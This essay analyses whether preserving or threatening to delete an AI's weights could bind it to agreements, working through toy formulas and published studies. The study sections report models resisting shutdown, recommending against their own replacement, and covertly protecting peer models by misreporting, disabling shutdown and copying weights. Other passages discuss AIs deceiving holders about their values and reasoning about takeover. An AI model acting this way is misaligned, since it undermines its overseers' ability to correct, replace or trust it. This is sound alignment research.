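Anthropic hasn't promised to keep all its old models running, because the cost rises with every model it serves. Its customer page *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Its promise to preserve weights therefore offers more to an AI that values its weights than to one that values its running process. *Model weight preservation* reports three chatbots' estimates of the cost of preserving all the hardware that runs one Claude model. The estimates were between a million and a hundred million times the cost of storing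 a single copy of the weights, which the chatbots put at under $100 a year.

A promise to keep an AI's weights gives it something to lose. But if the promise is unconditional, the company can't also threaten to destroy the weights of a model that cheats. The mathematician Olle Häggström, quoted in the essay, objects to an unconditional promise for a different reason. If a company discovered that one of its models could help build biological weapons, keeping the weights where someone could steal them might be reckless. The essay calls this objection fairly compelling and suggests that a promise with exceptions for safety would be easier to believe than an unconditional one. With an exception for models that break agreements, the promise would work something like an escrow.

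Retired models have said little to suggest that they dread deletion. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked the company to standardise its interviews with retiring models and to help users who would miss a model. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3 said it was "at peace with my own retirement" but hoped that its "spark" would endure in some form to guide later models. This sounds more like concern for a character or a line of models than for a particular set of weights. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, and gave it a blog when it said it would like to keep sharing its thoughts.

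Both models knew, or could have guessed, that the company would keep their weights, so they weren't facing the penalty that an escrow would impose. Anthropic also warns that a model's answers may depend on the setting and on how much it trusts the company.

Claude Opus 4 objected more strongly. In fictional tests where it faced replacement, it argued for its continued existence, especially if the new model didn't share its values. Both parts of L could contribute to this. Replacement would set back its values more if the successor didn't share them, as 80(1 − pf) would predict. But "especially" suggests that it objected to some extent even when the successor did share them. That could reflect a wish to survive for its own sake, or Opus 4 may have thought the successor would do a worse job.

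Anthropic wants to train later models to take retirement more calmly. If it succeeds, s will fall, and their weights will be worth less as hostages.

### Preferences that cost little to satisfy

If an AI does want its weights kept, developers can keep them for very little money. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should grant most such wishes, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control and granting them doesn't make the AI much less useful or more ambitious. The post compares these wishes to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so societies try to make sure people can get food honestly. Similarly, an AI that can get what it wants only by deceiving its developers has a reason to deceive them, even if it wants very little.

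Suppose all an AI's unintended wishes take few resources to satisfy, and its developers offer it 99% of the most it could get by taking over. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that they will keep their promise, it should try to take over only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 89% (0.99 × 0.9). Some AIs will also have wishes that nobody can satisfy with few resources. For example, storing its weights for a few years won't satisfy an AI that wants all the world's farmland.

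Redwood Research's proposal works much like an escrow, because the AI loses its reward if it misbehaves. Stored weights suit this arrangement well because they cost very little to keep and might still be worth more to the AI than anything else it could lose. This is close to Friedman's ideal hostage, at least if nobody else has a use for the model. But storing the weights would also cost a rival very little. Redwood Research warns that a rival could win over an AI by granting its inexpensive wishes, and a rival who secretly stored a second copy of the weights would remove the threat of losing them.

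It would also be hard to find out how much the AI cares about its continuation. Redwood Research proposes offering an AI a choice between a certain payment and a gamble, over many tasks, and honouring whatever it picks. This works for rewards that developers can give separately for each task, but they either store the weights permanently or they don't, so they would have to lie to repeat the experiment. Otherwise, they would have to rely on hypothetical questions or on what the AI says about itself. When the post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 about its preferences that would be easy to satisfy, it denied having any lasting desire for "reward, money, praise, or continued existence". The author was unsure how far to believe it.

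An AI might want a high score from whoever grades its work. Redwood Research thinks this is the most likely of the preferences that developers could easily satisfy, and it has nothing to do with survival. Its post gives the example of an AI called Alex that wants its developers to calculate a training update using the highest possible reward, but doesn't care whether anyone runs the updated model. The developers could do the calculation, discard the result and leave the working model unchanged.

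Alex has a self-regarding preference, but its weights would be almost useless as a hostage. Suppose it has promised not to look at the answers to a test, and looking would raise its score from 0.7 to 1. If the holder deletes its weights the next day, Alex already has its score and loses nothing it wants. It would keep its promise if the developers were likely to catch it looking and set the score to zero. An AI that wanted as many high scores as possible over years of work would lose something it wants if its weights were deleted, because it would need them to earn those scores.

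## What tests of current models show

Researchers have put language models in situations where someone is about to switch them off, replace them or erase them, and recorded what the models do. These tests are the closest thing to evidence about how an AI would respond to a threat against its weights. But many of them involve a threat only to a running process, not to the stored weights, and they usually specify little or nothing about a successor's goals.

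It can also be hard to tell why a model resists. A model whose goal is to finish a task has a use for its weights until the task is done, while one whose goal is to survive has a use for them indefinitely. The two might behave identically in a ten-minute test, but in a ten-year agreement, the threat of losing its weights would bind the first model only until it finished its task.

### Maths problems interrupted by a shutdown

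The largest test, by the AI safety group Palisade Research, covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026). As Thorstad describes it, each model worked through a list of maths problems and had to request each new one. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

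Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. The models had a task to complete, and as far as they knew, the shutdown would only interrupt it. The shutdown also threatened very little, because a commercial model runs on many machines at once and its weights stay on file when one of them stops. The scenario included no successor either, so only the rest of the maths was at stake.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the user added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% when the user said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

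Schlatter and colleagues also report that some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to, well above the 72% for Grok 4. The position of the instruction may explain the gap. The researchers were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing directions a model receives before the user's first message, than when it came from the user.

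A strong wish to survive shouldn't depend so much on the wording or placement of a sentence, but a wish to finish the task might, because the model has to work out which of two instructions the user cares about more. Thorstad adds that this is one study of one task, and that most of the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came from a single model.

### When shutdown has clear priority

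Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who work on interpreting models at Google DeepMind, built a similar test to find out why models resisted. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, since they counted a model as complying only if it went straight on to the shutdown. A model that stopped to look around first failed, even if it later shut down. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

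| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often it went straight to shutdown |
|---|---:|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but it will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| No clear priority, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

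OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. Thorstad cites this complete compliance under clearer instructions as a reason not to infer too much from Palisade's results.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the same explanation. In runs where it failed to comply after a warning, the reasoning cited a need to complete the main task or at least avoid losing progress. In 89% of those runs, it also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The researchers compare Gemini to an escape room player who hears that taking the next key will end the game early, and who might reasonably think the announcement is another puzzle.

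The version in which the model would be wiped comes closest to an escrow, because it threatens the model itself and not just the machine. But Gemini may not have believed the threat. It could have guessed that Google had other copies of its weights, and it often suspected that the situation was artificial. The researchers described its replacement only as newer, without saying what goals it would have.

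Even if all three models believed they were about to be erased, their compliance shows only that any preference for surviving was weaker than their tendency to follow a clear instruction. The researchers say that a mild preference might exist, but that this test is too noisy to measure it. A developer wouldn't need to take such a model's weights hostage, because the developer could tell the model to keep its agreement.

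The shutdown after the task is more informative. By then, the models had submitted their answers and no longer needed the process running them, and they let it stop. An AI that values its survival only as a means should behave this way. If a model wanted only to finish its problems, its weights would be a poor hostage for the same reason as those of Alex, the AI that wanted only a high score.

### What Palisade says in reply

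Palisade's researchers disagree that this refutes them. They say they never claimed that models had a general wish to survive, and that they themselves interpreted the results as a drive to complete tasks. The two groups have discussed this point and agree on it.

Researchers still disagree about how much clearer instructions can reduce resistance to shutdown. Palisade found that some models still resisted when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. It concluded that removing the ambiguity lowers resistance but "often does not eliminate it", as quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the test, Palisade's wording worked less well than their own. BlueDot Impact published a small replication in which clearer instructions eliminated o4-mini's resistance, with a warning that it might return in more realistic or higher-stakes settings.

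Palisade also points out that there are endless ways to write a prompt and that some will remove almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard researchers had to search. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt, which makes it less likely that the behaviour is a quirk of one prompt. But Palisade acknowledges that finding a behaviour easily doesn't show what causes it.

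Other AI safety researchers have argued about whether a drive to complete tasks is reassuring. One critic said that the models' reasoning matched what the argument for instrumental convergence predicts, since staying on would help them finish their tasks, and that clearer instructions only outweighed this reason. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he worries much less about a model that takes its goal from its instructions than about one that keeps its own goal across conversations. The critic answered that a model doesn't need a lasting goal, because almost any goal it receives will give it a new reason to stay on.

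The critic may well be right about the danger, but a hostage can bind an AI only if the AI's goal lasts. A model might agree to something on Monday while planning a garden, then see a chance to cheat on Friday while checking accounts. On Friday its goal is to finish the accounts, and deleting its weights next month would not affect that, even if the model would resist being shut down in the next hour. The forest AI can be bound for years only because its goal is forest in every conversation.

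### Judging a replacement

Migliarini and colleagues tested whether models recommend keeping themselves in service when a better system is available. A model that does so can't be trying to finish an interrupted task. They showed each model the test scores of 1,000 pairs of systems, one already in use and a candidate whose average score was up to five percentage points higher. Each model judged every pair twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate.

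The researchers counted it as self-preservation when a model recommended keeping the old system while playing the old system, but recommended the new system while playing the new one. More than half of the 23 models did this in over 40% of the pairs. The rate was 78% for a fast version of Grok 4 and 61% for GPT-5.2, but only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models playing the old system often invented drawbacks to switching, but dismissed the same drawbacks when playing the new one.

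The researchers also had models compare the two systems as outsiders, to see which role was distorting their judgement. The outsiders mostly agreed with the candidates, so the bias came mainly from models in the role of the system about to be replaced. The bias persisted when the researchers described that system as a security risk that sometimes produced malicious code. Six models tested on this version still reversed themselves in 31% to 78% of pairs.

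These results look more like a wish to survive than Palisade's do. Suppose the successor is certain to appear (p = 1) and would add 2% more forest than the old AI would have (f = 1.02). By the formula L = 80(1 − pf) + s, the old AI's loss is then s − 1.6 units. If the switch itself causes no loss, the old AI has a reason to stay only if s is more than 1.6.

But some models yielded to the other system as the gap between the two grew. An AI that stepped aside for a successor that was 5% better would have an s of less than 4 units. s had to be above 8.7 to stop the AI from cheating for a gain of 15 in the earlier example, where a successor with the same goals was nearly certain. So an AI could be biased towards itself in close cases and still be far too willing to give up its weights for the threat of losing them to stop it from cheating.

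That calculation is only an illustration, because the worse performance would have hurt the company, and the models in the test weren't giving up anything they wanted. The models may not have been protecting themselves, either. They argued for an imaginary candidate as soon as the prompt told them to play that role, even though caring about their own weights would give them no reason to want an imaginary company to install it. They may instead have been arguing for whichever system the prompt called "you".

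The basic version doesn't include the successor's goals, but the researchers varied the successor's relationship to the old system. For one Qwen model, describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate from 77% to 68%, while mentioning a competitor raised it to 81%. For a version of the same model that reasons at length before answering, the fine-tuned description lowered the rate from 33% to 17%, but this drop is less reliable because the 33% varied by about 15 points between runs. A fine-tuned successor may share some of the old system's goals, but the researchers never said that it would.

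Models also favoured their own company's products when the researchers used real names and published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred its successor Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any model, including those with lower scores. Its low rate of self-preservation may therefore come from excessive deference rather than good judgement.

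The deletion question in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* is the most direct threat to stored weights among the tests described here. The models weren't in the middle of a task when they answered it, and their answers depended heavily on what they had learned to identify with.

In the same study, researchers asked models to approve a complete copy of themselves in a place that already had a system able to do the work. The original models approved 15% of the time, while those that identified with their weights approved 53% of the time. An AI that cares about its weights has more to lose if someone holding them hostage destroys them, but it also has more reason to make sure another copy exists. These models only answered questions, though, and had no means of copying anything.

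### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model from shutdown, though nobody had asked them to. They gave misleading reports about the other model, disabled its shutdown process, and copied its weights elsewhere. Some of these behaviours occurred in up to 99% of trials.

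*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study, which tested seven of the models. The researchers, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, invented an AI company and had one model assess another's work or manage the files that held the other's weights. If the first model did its job honestly, the other would be shut down. The first model learned about their past dealings from documents it found during the task.

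In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied such a model's weights in up to 97%. All the models tested also protected uncooperative models to some extent, though less. Most acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

Here the threat did extend to stored weights, at least in the trials that involved files. But the weights belonged to another model, and the scenario concerned that model's poor performance, not any successor's goals. Trying to finish the assigned task can't explain the results, because the models sabotaged that task. Kahn mentions March 2026 research by Google DeepMind that found models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when their prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Song told him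 that her team's prompts contained no such language.

The behaviour could be a serious problem for an escrow if the holder relied on an AI to manage the weights. Suppose that AI saved the weights in 97% of cases, as Gemini 3 Pro did at its most protective. The weights would then be destroyed after only 3% of breaches. With L at 80, the forest AI's expected loss from a breach would be 2.4 units, so it would cheat for a gain of 15, even though it valued its weights as highly as before.

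### Harm, stories or survival?

Song says her team doesn't know why the models did this. The paper suggests several explanations, including a broad aversion to harm, imitation of patterns in the training data, and a genuine motive to preserve models.

Developers train models not to harm people, and a model might extend this to other AIs. That fits what Claude Haiku 4.5 said about ethics and appeals, and it could explain why models protected even other models that had treated them badly. It explains the deception less well, since the same training teaches models not to mislead people. But a model might still deceive people to protect another AI, just as a person who normally never lies might lie to save someone's life.

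Imitation explains the loyalty better. Human writing is full of characters who break the rules to rescue a partner, and has fewer who do so for someone they dislike. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, the other model would "lose its partner", a phrase that could have come from a film. The researchers also repeated the file-copying trials with tools that companies use to run AI agents, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. The behaviour is therefore less likely to depend on an obviously artificial setting, although the agents were still given the same fictional scenario.

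Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in only 1% of trials when there was no other model in the story, but in 31% on average when there was one. This doesn't fit a general goal of preserving AIs, because we would expect a model with that goal to protect itself at least as eagerly as it protects others. A model that valued its own existence for its own sake should have resisted in both cases, so the increase looks more like concern for the other model, or for the relationship between them. A goal of preserving only other AIs would fit these numbers, though it seems an odd goal for training to produce.

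Aversion to harm and imitation therefore seem more likely explanations than a wish to survive, and both may contribute. Neither gives a hostage holder much reason to expect that a model would keep a promise in order to save its own weights. A model averse to harm might be reluctant to cheat even if its weights were not at stake. One imitating a story might do whatever its character would do, and in some stories the hero gives up his life so that his friends can win.

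### Newer models and the problem of suspicion

AI companies have released newer models than the ones in these studies. Each comes with a system card, a report on the tests its developer ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says the model has no new concerning alignment properties. This general judgement doesn't by itself show how the model would respond to the deletion of its weights.

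In September, OpenAI reported a test of whether models exceed their authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The models in Palisade's results that resisted shutdown to finish a task were also overstepping to get it done, so if the improvement carried over to shutdown, Astra would resist less. But the test measured whether models respect the limits of a task, and an AI could do that and still care about its weights.

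OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after first publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. One reason is that models may detect that they are being tested. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples when it was reasoning at length.

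A model's suspicion that it is being tested can push the results in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have resisted shutdown partly because it thought the shutdown was a puzzle. But when Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen that it was being evaluated, its rate of self-preservation fell from 33% to 20%. The rate for the version that answers straight away hardly changed.

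A threat to a model's weights is especially hard to test if the model doesn't believe it. If the model thinks the situation is imaginary, its L in the test is zero, however much it cares about its real weights. A real escrow might therefore bind a model that seemed unmoved by the threat in a test. It's also possible that a model that begged for its weights in a test was only playing a part.

### Resistance that costs nothing

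None of the tests reported here makes a model weigh a gain from breaking an agreement against the loss of something it has pledged. In Palisade's test, a model that resisted shutdown got to finish its problems and faced no penalty for disobeying. By contrast, an AI with its weights in escrow can protect them only by giving up what it would gain from breaking the agreement.

An AI that resists shutdown 97% of the time doesn't necessarily value its survival 97 times as much as one that resists 1% of the time. It might resist whenever it can do so without giving anything up, yet still accept deletion in return for a small gain.

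The models had not promised anything either. Palisade told the models it tested to allow shutdown. A party to an agreement has accepted terms in return for some benefit, and may care about its reputation or keeping its word, so a model that disobeys an instruction wouldn't necessarily break a promise.

Most of the threats in these tests were to take effect at once, or as soon as the model had answered. Escrowed weights have to deter an AI that could cheat today and lose the weights only after the holder confirmed the breach, perhaps weeks later. A model that resists shutdown to do one more maths problem hasn't shown that it would give up anything now to exist next month.

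## Judging what the weights are worth to the AI, and what else it could pledge

A holder who accepts an AI's weights as security has to judge whether the AI would mind losing them enough to keep its word. The holder can find out what the weights cost to train and what a rival would pay for them. But how much the AI would mind losing them depends on its goals, which the holder may not be able to see.

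The law and economics scholar Parisi (2017) describes this as a general difficulty with hostages. Collateral, such as a house that secures a loan, is usually worth about the same to both parties, so the lender can tell from its price what the borrower stands to lose. A good hostage is worth more to the giver than to the holder. Parisi credits Williamson with the example of a besieged king who gives up the uglier of his two daughters, because the enemy is less likely to run off with her. But something that nobody else wants may have no market price, so the holder can't look up its value to the giver.

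An AI that wants an agreement has a reason to exaggerate how much it values its weights. If they are worth 4 units of forest to it and it persuades the holder that they are worth 80, it can benefit from the agreement, then break it and lose little. Once it has broken its promise, it has a reason to claim that it doesn't care what happens to the weights, as John Marshal supposedly did about his son when he defied Stephen.

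An AI that would suffer from losing its weights may prefer not to say so. Redwood Research points out that humans and AIs would both have reasons to misrepresent what they privately know, and that an AI might reveal nothing until it was confident that humans wouldn't exploit the information. A holder who learned that L was 80 could threaten to delete the weights unless the AI made concessions outside the deal. So the AI that talks most about its attachment to its weights could be the one that deletion would harm least.

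The holder also has to estimate G. Friedman writes that Fenrir underestimated how badly the gods wanted him bound. He could have made that mistake even if he had known exactly what Tyr's hand was worth to them.

### When giving a hostage is a signal

The holder might learn something from the AI's willingness to give a hostage at all. Besides deterring a breach and compensating the victim, a hostage can signal something about the giver that the other party can't observe (Raub 2004).

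In Raub's example, an employer must decide whether to pay for a new employee's training. Some employees expect a better offer elsewhere and could leave once trained, while others have no such prospects. The employer knows roughly how common each kind is, but not which kind this employee is. The employee can give a hostage by buying a house near the job, since leaving would then mean the expense and upheaval of another move.

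If employees with and without other prospects both buy a house, the purchase doesn't show which kind the employer has hired. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. The employer can still trust the employee to stay if moving again would cost enough to stop even someone with a better offer from leaving. In a separating equilibrium, only the employee without other prospects buys a house, so the purchase shows that he will stay.

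Giving a hostage distinguishes reliable employees from unreliable ones only if it harms the reliable ones less. This harm is separate from the loss of the hostage, and the employee bears it even if he never cheats. In Raub's example, an employee who has settled near his job is in a weaker position to bargain with other employers, which matters only if other employers want to hire him.

An AI's pledge could work as a signal in the same way. Suppose the AI must run only on the holder's machines while the agreement lasts. An AI with a secret offer from a rival company would lose more from this condition than an AI without one, so accepting it would be some evidence that the AI had no such offer. But that evidence comes from the confinement, and would be just as strong if the AI placed no value on its weights.

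Raub's model assumes that reliable and unreliable givers value the hostage equally, so it doesn't cover an AI that secretly places no value on its weights. When the giver's valuation is hidden, offering the hostage can be a misleading signal of reliability.

### An AI that pledges weights it doesn't need

Suppose two AIs both want forest, and the holder can't tell them apart. One has no successor, so L is 80. The other is 95% sure that a perfect successor would replace it, so L is 4 by the formula for successors. The agreement is worth 10 units to either AI, and breaking it would bring a further 15. As before, the holder destroys the weights with probability 0.95 after a breach and 0.05 otherwise. The table shows how many units of forest each AI expects to gain or lose, compared with making no agreement.

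| | Accepts and keeps its promise | Accepts and breaks its promise |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI with no successor (L = 80) | 6 | −51 |
| AI with a like-minded successor (L = 4) | 9.8 | 21.2 |

Both AIs accept, so the holder can't tell them apart by their willingness to pledge their weights. The AI with no successor then keeps its promise, and the other breaks it. If the holder gains 10 from a kept promise and loses 30 from a broken one, it should make the agreement only if it is more than 75% sure it is dealing with the AI that has no successor.

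The AI that plans to cheat also has more to gain from the agreement. If the agreement were worth only 3 units, the AI with no successor would refuse it, because it would expect to lose 4 units from the risk of losing its weights by accident. The AI that plans to cheat would still accept, since it could expect to gain about 14 units by cheating. An offer to pledge weights would then be a sign that the AI didn't need them.

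Patell and Guest describe a similar problem with states. A country that plans to use powerful AI against its rivals gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful country does, so it will give up at least as much to look peaceful. They therefore think losses a country bears whatever it does later are poorly suited to showing restraint. They have more hope for losses it takes in advance and recovers by behaving well.

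Some experimental evidence supports using recoverable costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, compared four ways of making a signal costly. All four made the signal more credible when costs were high, but only recoverable costs did so when costs were low. This gives little reassurance to someone holding an AI's weights. An AI that keeps running while its weights are in escrow gives up almost nothing in advance, and the holder can't see how much it would lose later.

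The holder could try to find out what the weights are worth to the AI by offering to buy and delete them. If it offers 30 units of forest, the AI with a successor should accept, because it would gain 26 units after subtracting the loss of its weights, but only about 21 if it declined, made the agreement and then cheated. The AI with no successor should decline, because it would lose 50 units by selling. An offer of 20 units wouldn't separate them, since both would decline. The holder therefore has to offer more than the 15 units at stake in the breach and be ready to hand them over. The AI also has to believe that the holder will do so.

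### Pledging successors as well

If a like-minded successor makes the weights a poor hostage, the AI could put the successor at risk too. The agreement could require that, after a breach, the holder destroy the weights and the developers change their training methods so that the next model doesn't share the old one's goals. This lowers p, the chance in the binding condition that a successor carries on the AI's work, and so raises L. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the successor would be a perfect replacement, L rises from 8 to 72. The expected loss from a breach then rises from 7.2 units to 64.8, far more than the gain of 15.

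The AI doesn't decide how its developers train their next model, so the developers would have to join the agreement and know which goal to avoid. Changing the training data between models, as Redwood Research suggests, might lower p without any pledge or anyone identifying the goal. But it wouldn't stop a different company from building an AI that wanted forest.

The developers might not want to carry out the threat, either. If they trained the AI to restore forests because they want forests restored, then abandoning that goal would hurt them as well as the AI. The threat is easier to believe when nobody intended the AI to have its goal.

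A successor could instead inherit the promise. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would help build a new system only if it kept the same guarantees, with each generation holding the next to the same condition. If the forest AI's successors had to give back any land it gained by cheating, G would fall. Patell and Guest expect this kind of inheritance to be extremely hard to achieve, because developers can't yet reliably control even one generation's behaviour. They also warn that a method for controlling the behaviour of every later AI could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

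### Pledging part of the goal itself

Suppose the forest AI pledges a fund that will pay for 30 units of planting, and a trustee will spend the money on something else if the AI breaks its promise. This loss doesn't depend on whether the AI survives or who takes over its work. If the weights are worth only 8 units because of a successor, pledging both raises L to 38. The expected loss from a breach is then 34.2 units, and the AI keeps its promise. The fund alone would be enough, since the expected loss would be 0.9 × 30 = 27 units. The AI therefore needn't put its weights at risk.

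The holder still has to know what the AI wants. If the AI secretly cares about something else, it can give up a planting fund as easily as weights it doesn't need. The AI could instead pledge resources that help with almost any goal. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy (2026)* suggests that AI agents could deposit computing time and forfeit it if they violated a contract. It also suggests making an agent's record public, so that cheating would lose it future work, or holding back its pay until someone had checked the work. An agent that broke the rules would lose the pay and owe a penalty in proportion to the violation. Unlike deletion, such a penalty can be reduced to fit a small breach.

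Money and computing time are also useful to the holder, which gives it a reason to claim a breach that never happened. The agreement could remove that reason by sending whatever the AI forfeits to a third party. A project that only the AI values carries less of this risk. For example, if the AI cared unusually strongly about larches, a larch plantation could be as good a hostage as Williamson's plainer princess, provided the holder could tell that the AI really cared about them.

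The size of the stake may also have to change. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could make a country so much richer that a sum that would be a serious loss today becomes trivial. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or pledging things that wouldn't become more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Similarly, as an AI becomes more capable, what it could gain from a breach may grow while the stake stays the same. A fund worth 30 units of forest would not deter an AI that could now gain 60 by cheating.

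An AI also needs something to pledge. The law doesn't treat it as a person, so it can't own a fund in the ordinary way. But the foundation in Redwood Research's proposal could hold the money, with trustees who make contracts on the AI's behalf.

### Making smaller promises

The parties could accept that L is small and make an agreement in which G is smaller. If L is 8 and q is 0.9, the weights can secure any promise that the AI would gain less than 7.2 units by breaking.

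Suppose the AI has promised to spend a budget as its owners direct, but could divert all of it and gain 15 units of forest. If the owners hand over the whole budget at once, the AI will cheat. If they release it in three equal parts, and check how the AI has spent each part before releasing the next, it can gain at most 5 units before they find out. Three separate promises would not help if the AI could break them all on the same day, because it would gain 15 units and lose its weights only once.

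Small promises are also harder to secure because the holder is reluctant to delete an AI over a small breach. If that reluctance lowers q to 0.5, the AI's expected loss is only 4 units, and it will divert even one part of the budget.

Good behaviour with a small budget also doesn't show that the AI can be trusted with a large one. The AI safety researcher Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that an agent with long-term plans would usually prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do when they are high. This way of using weights as a hostage therefore works only for agreements that stay small, and can't secure a promise as large as not taking over the world's farmland.

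### Coming to care about promises

The remedies so far change what the AI would gain or lose by cheating. Bostrom suggests changing the AI's goals instead. An agent that would otherwise miss out on good deals could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify this. He adds that agents able to change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals with each other.

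Suppose the forest AI comes to value keeping its word as much as c units of forest. Breaking the promise then gains it only 15 − c, so if c is more than 15, the AI keeps its promise without any hostage.

An AI that wanted only forest could have good reason to make this change. It would lose some forest whenever it kept a promise it would otherwise have broken, but it might gain more from agreements that nobody would have made with it before. Raub treats choosing one's own preferences as a variation on giving a hostage, and argues that selfish, rational actors would be willing to make such a choice. He also imagines a third party who shapes the promise-maker's preferences, much as parents shape their children's. An AI's developers could shape its preferences in this way.

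Once the AI really valued its promises, goal-content integrity would give it a reason not to change back after it had the benefits of the deal, since an AI that stopped caring about its promises would be likely to break them. Other people could still change the goal. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the usual training that makes it refuse certain requests. A partner would therefore have to check that the AI it was dealing with still had the verified goal.

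Verifying the goal is harder than adopting it. Leskelä points out that valuing one's commitments doesn't by itself make them credible to others. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs could read each other's source code. *Conditional Recall (2025)* mentions a formal version of this idea, called program equilibrium, in which agents commit to programs and inspect each other's before acting. It warns that this can fail if one agent can't fully inspect the other's code, or if the other can change it afterwards.

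Today's neural networks are hard to inspect in this way. Leskelä notes that, after years of work, most functions of a worm with only 302 neurons remain unexplained. A much more powerful system might judge an AI's honesty better, but she expects it would still have to rely partly on the AI's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. Even a full inspection could miss something the AI had already set up in the outside world.

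Better tools may eventually make verification easier. Redwood Research proposes keeping an AI's weights and records of what it did, so that people can later check whether it kept its side of a deal. This conflicts with using the weights as a hostage, because a holder who deleted them after a suspected breach would destroy some of the best evidence of whether the AI had cheated.

### Does the AI have to prove what it wants?

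If an AI could prove that it cared about its weights, it could perhaps also prove that it cared about its promises, and the holder wouldn't need a hostage. If it could prove neither, it seems the holder couldn't tell how much the AI valued its weights.

The first half of the dilemma assumes that the AI has a commitment to keeping its promises that it could prove. Suppose an inspector can read the AI's goals and finds that it wants forest, has no successor and doesn't care about keeping its word. The inspector then knows that its promises are worthless on their own and that its weights are a good hostage. If the AI could rewrite its goals, it could adopt Bostrom's solution instead, but an inspector may be able to read an AI's goals even when the AI can't rewrite them.

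A hostage can also help when an AI cares about its promises, but not enough to keep them without one. Suppose c is 10. The AI still gains 5 units by cheating for 15. Weights worth only 8 units to it would be enough to deter it, because they add an expected loss of 7.2. The hostage is unnecessary only when the AI can prove that its commitment outweighs everything it might gain from a breach.

The second half of the dilemma assumes that the holder must read the AI's goals to value its weights. Bostrom describes three other ways to predict what an advanced AI will want. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it may have inherited its motives from a copied human brain, or it may want things that are useful for many different goals. The third could let the holder estimate L while knowing almost nothing about the AI's final goals.

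Suppose an AI controls a budget of $1 million a year and will keep it for ten years if it keeps its promise. It could instead break the promise and steal $2 million at once. The holder can't measure L or G in units of the AI's goal, because it doesn't know what the AI would do with the money, but it can compare them. If each million is about equally useful to the AI whenever it arrives, L is five times G. With q at 0.9, the AI should keep its promise until it has only a little over two years of the budget left.

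The holder can partly check this estimate by asking whether the developers are training a replacement by the same methods, whether the replacement would take over the budget, and how much of the AI's work remains. It can't easily check whether the AI is impatient, or whether $2 million is enough for the AI to finish what it wants to do. But the holder doesn't need to be certain. In the example of the two AIs, it needed to be only 75% sure that its partner was the one with no successor, and facts about the AI's situation might make it that sure.

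So the dilemma doesn't hold for every promise, but it is much harder to escape when a breach could be large. If the AI could take control of everyone's budget, or achieve its goal permanently before the holder acted, its present circumstances would be a poor guide to what its weights would be worth to it afterwards. Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental reasons to keep a superintelligent AI safe, because an AI that cooperates only while cooperation serves its goal would turn on people as soon as betrayal served it better. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that blocks each action an AI requests until the AI proves that the action respects the contract. For some agreements, the parties could use a system like this to avoid judging motives at all.
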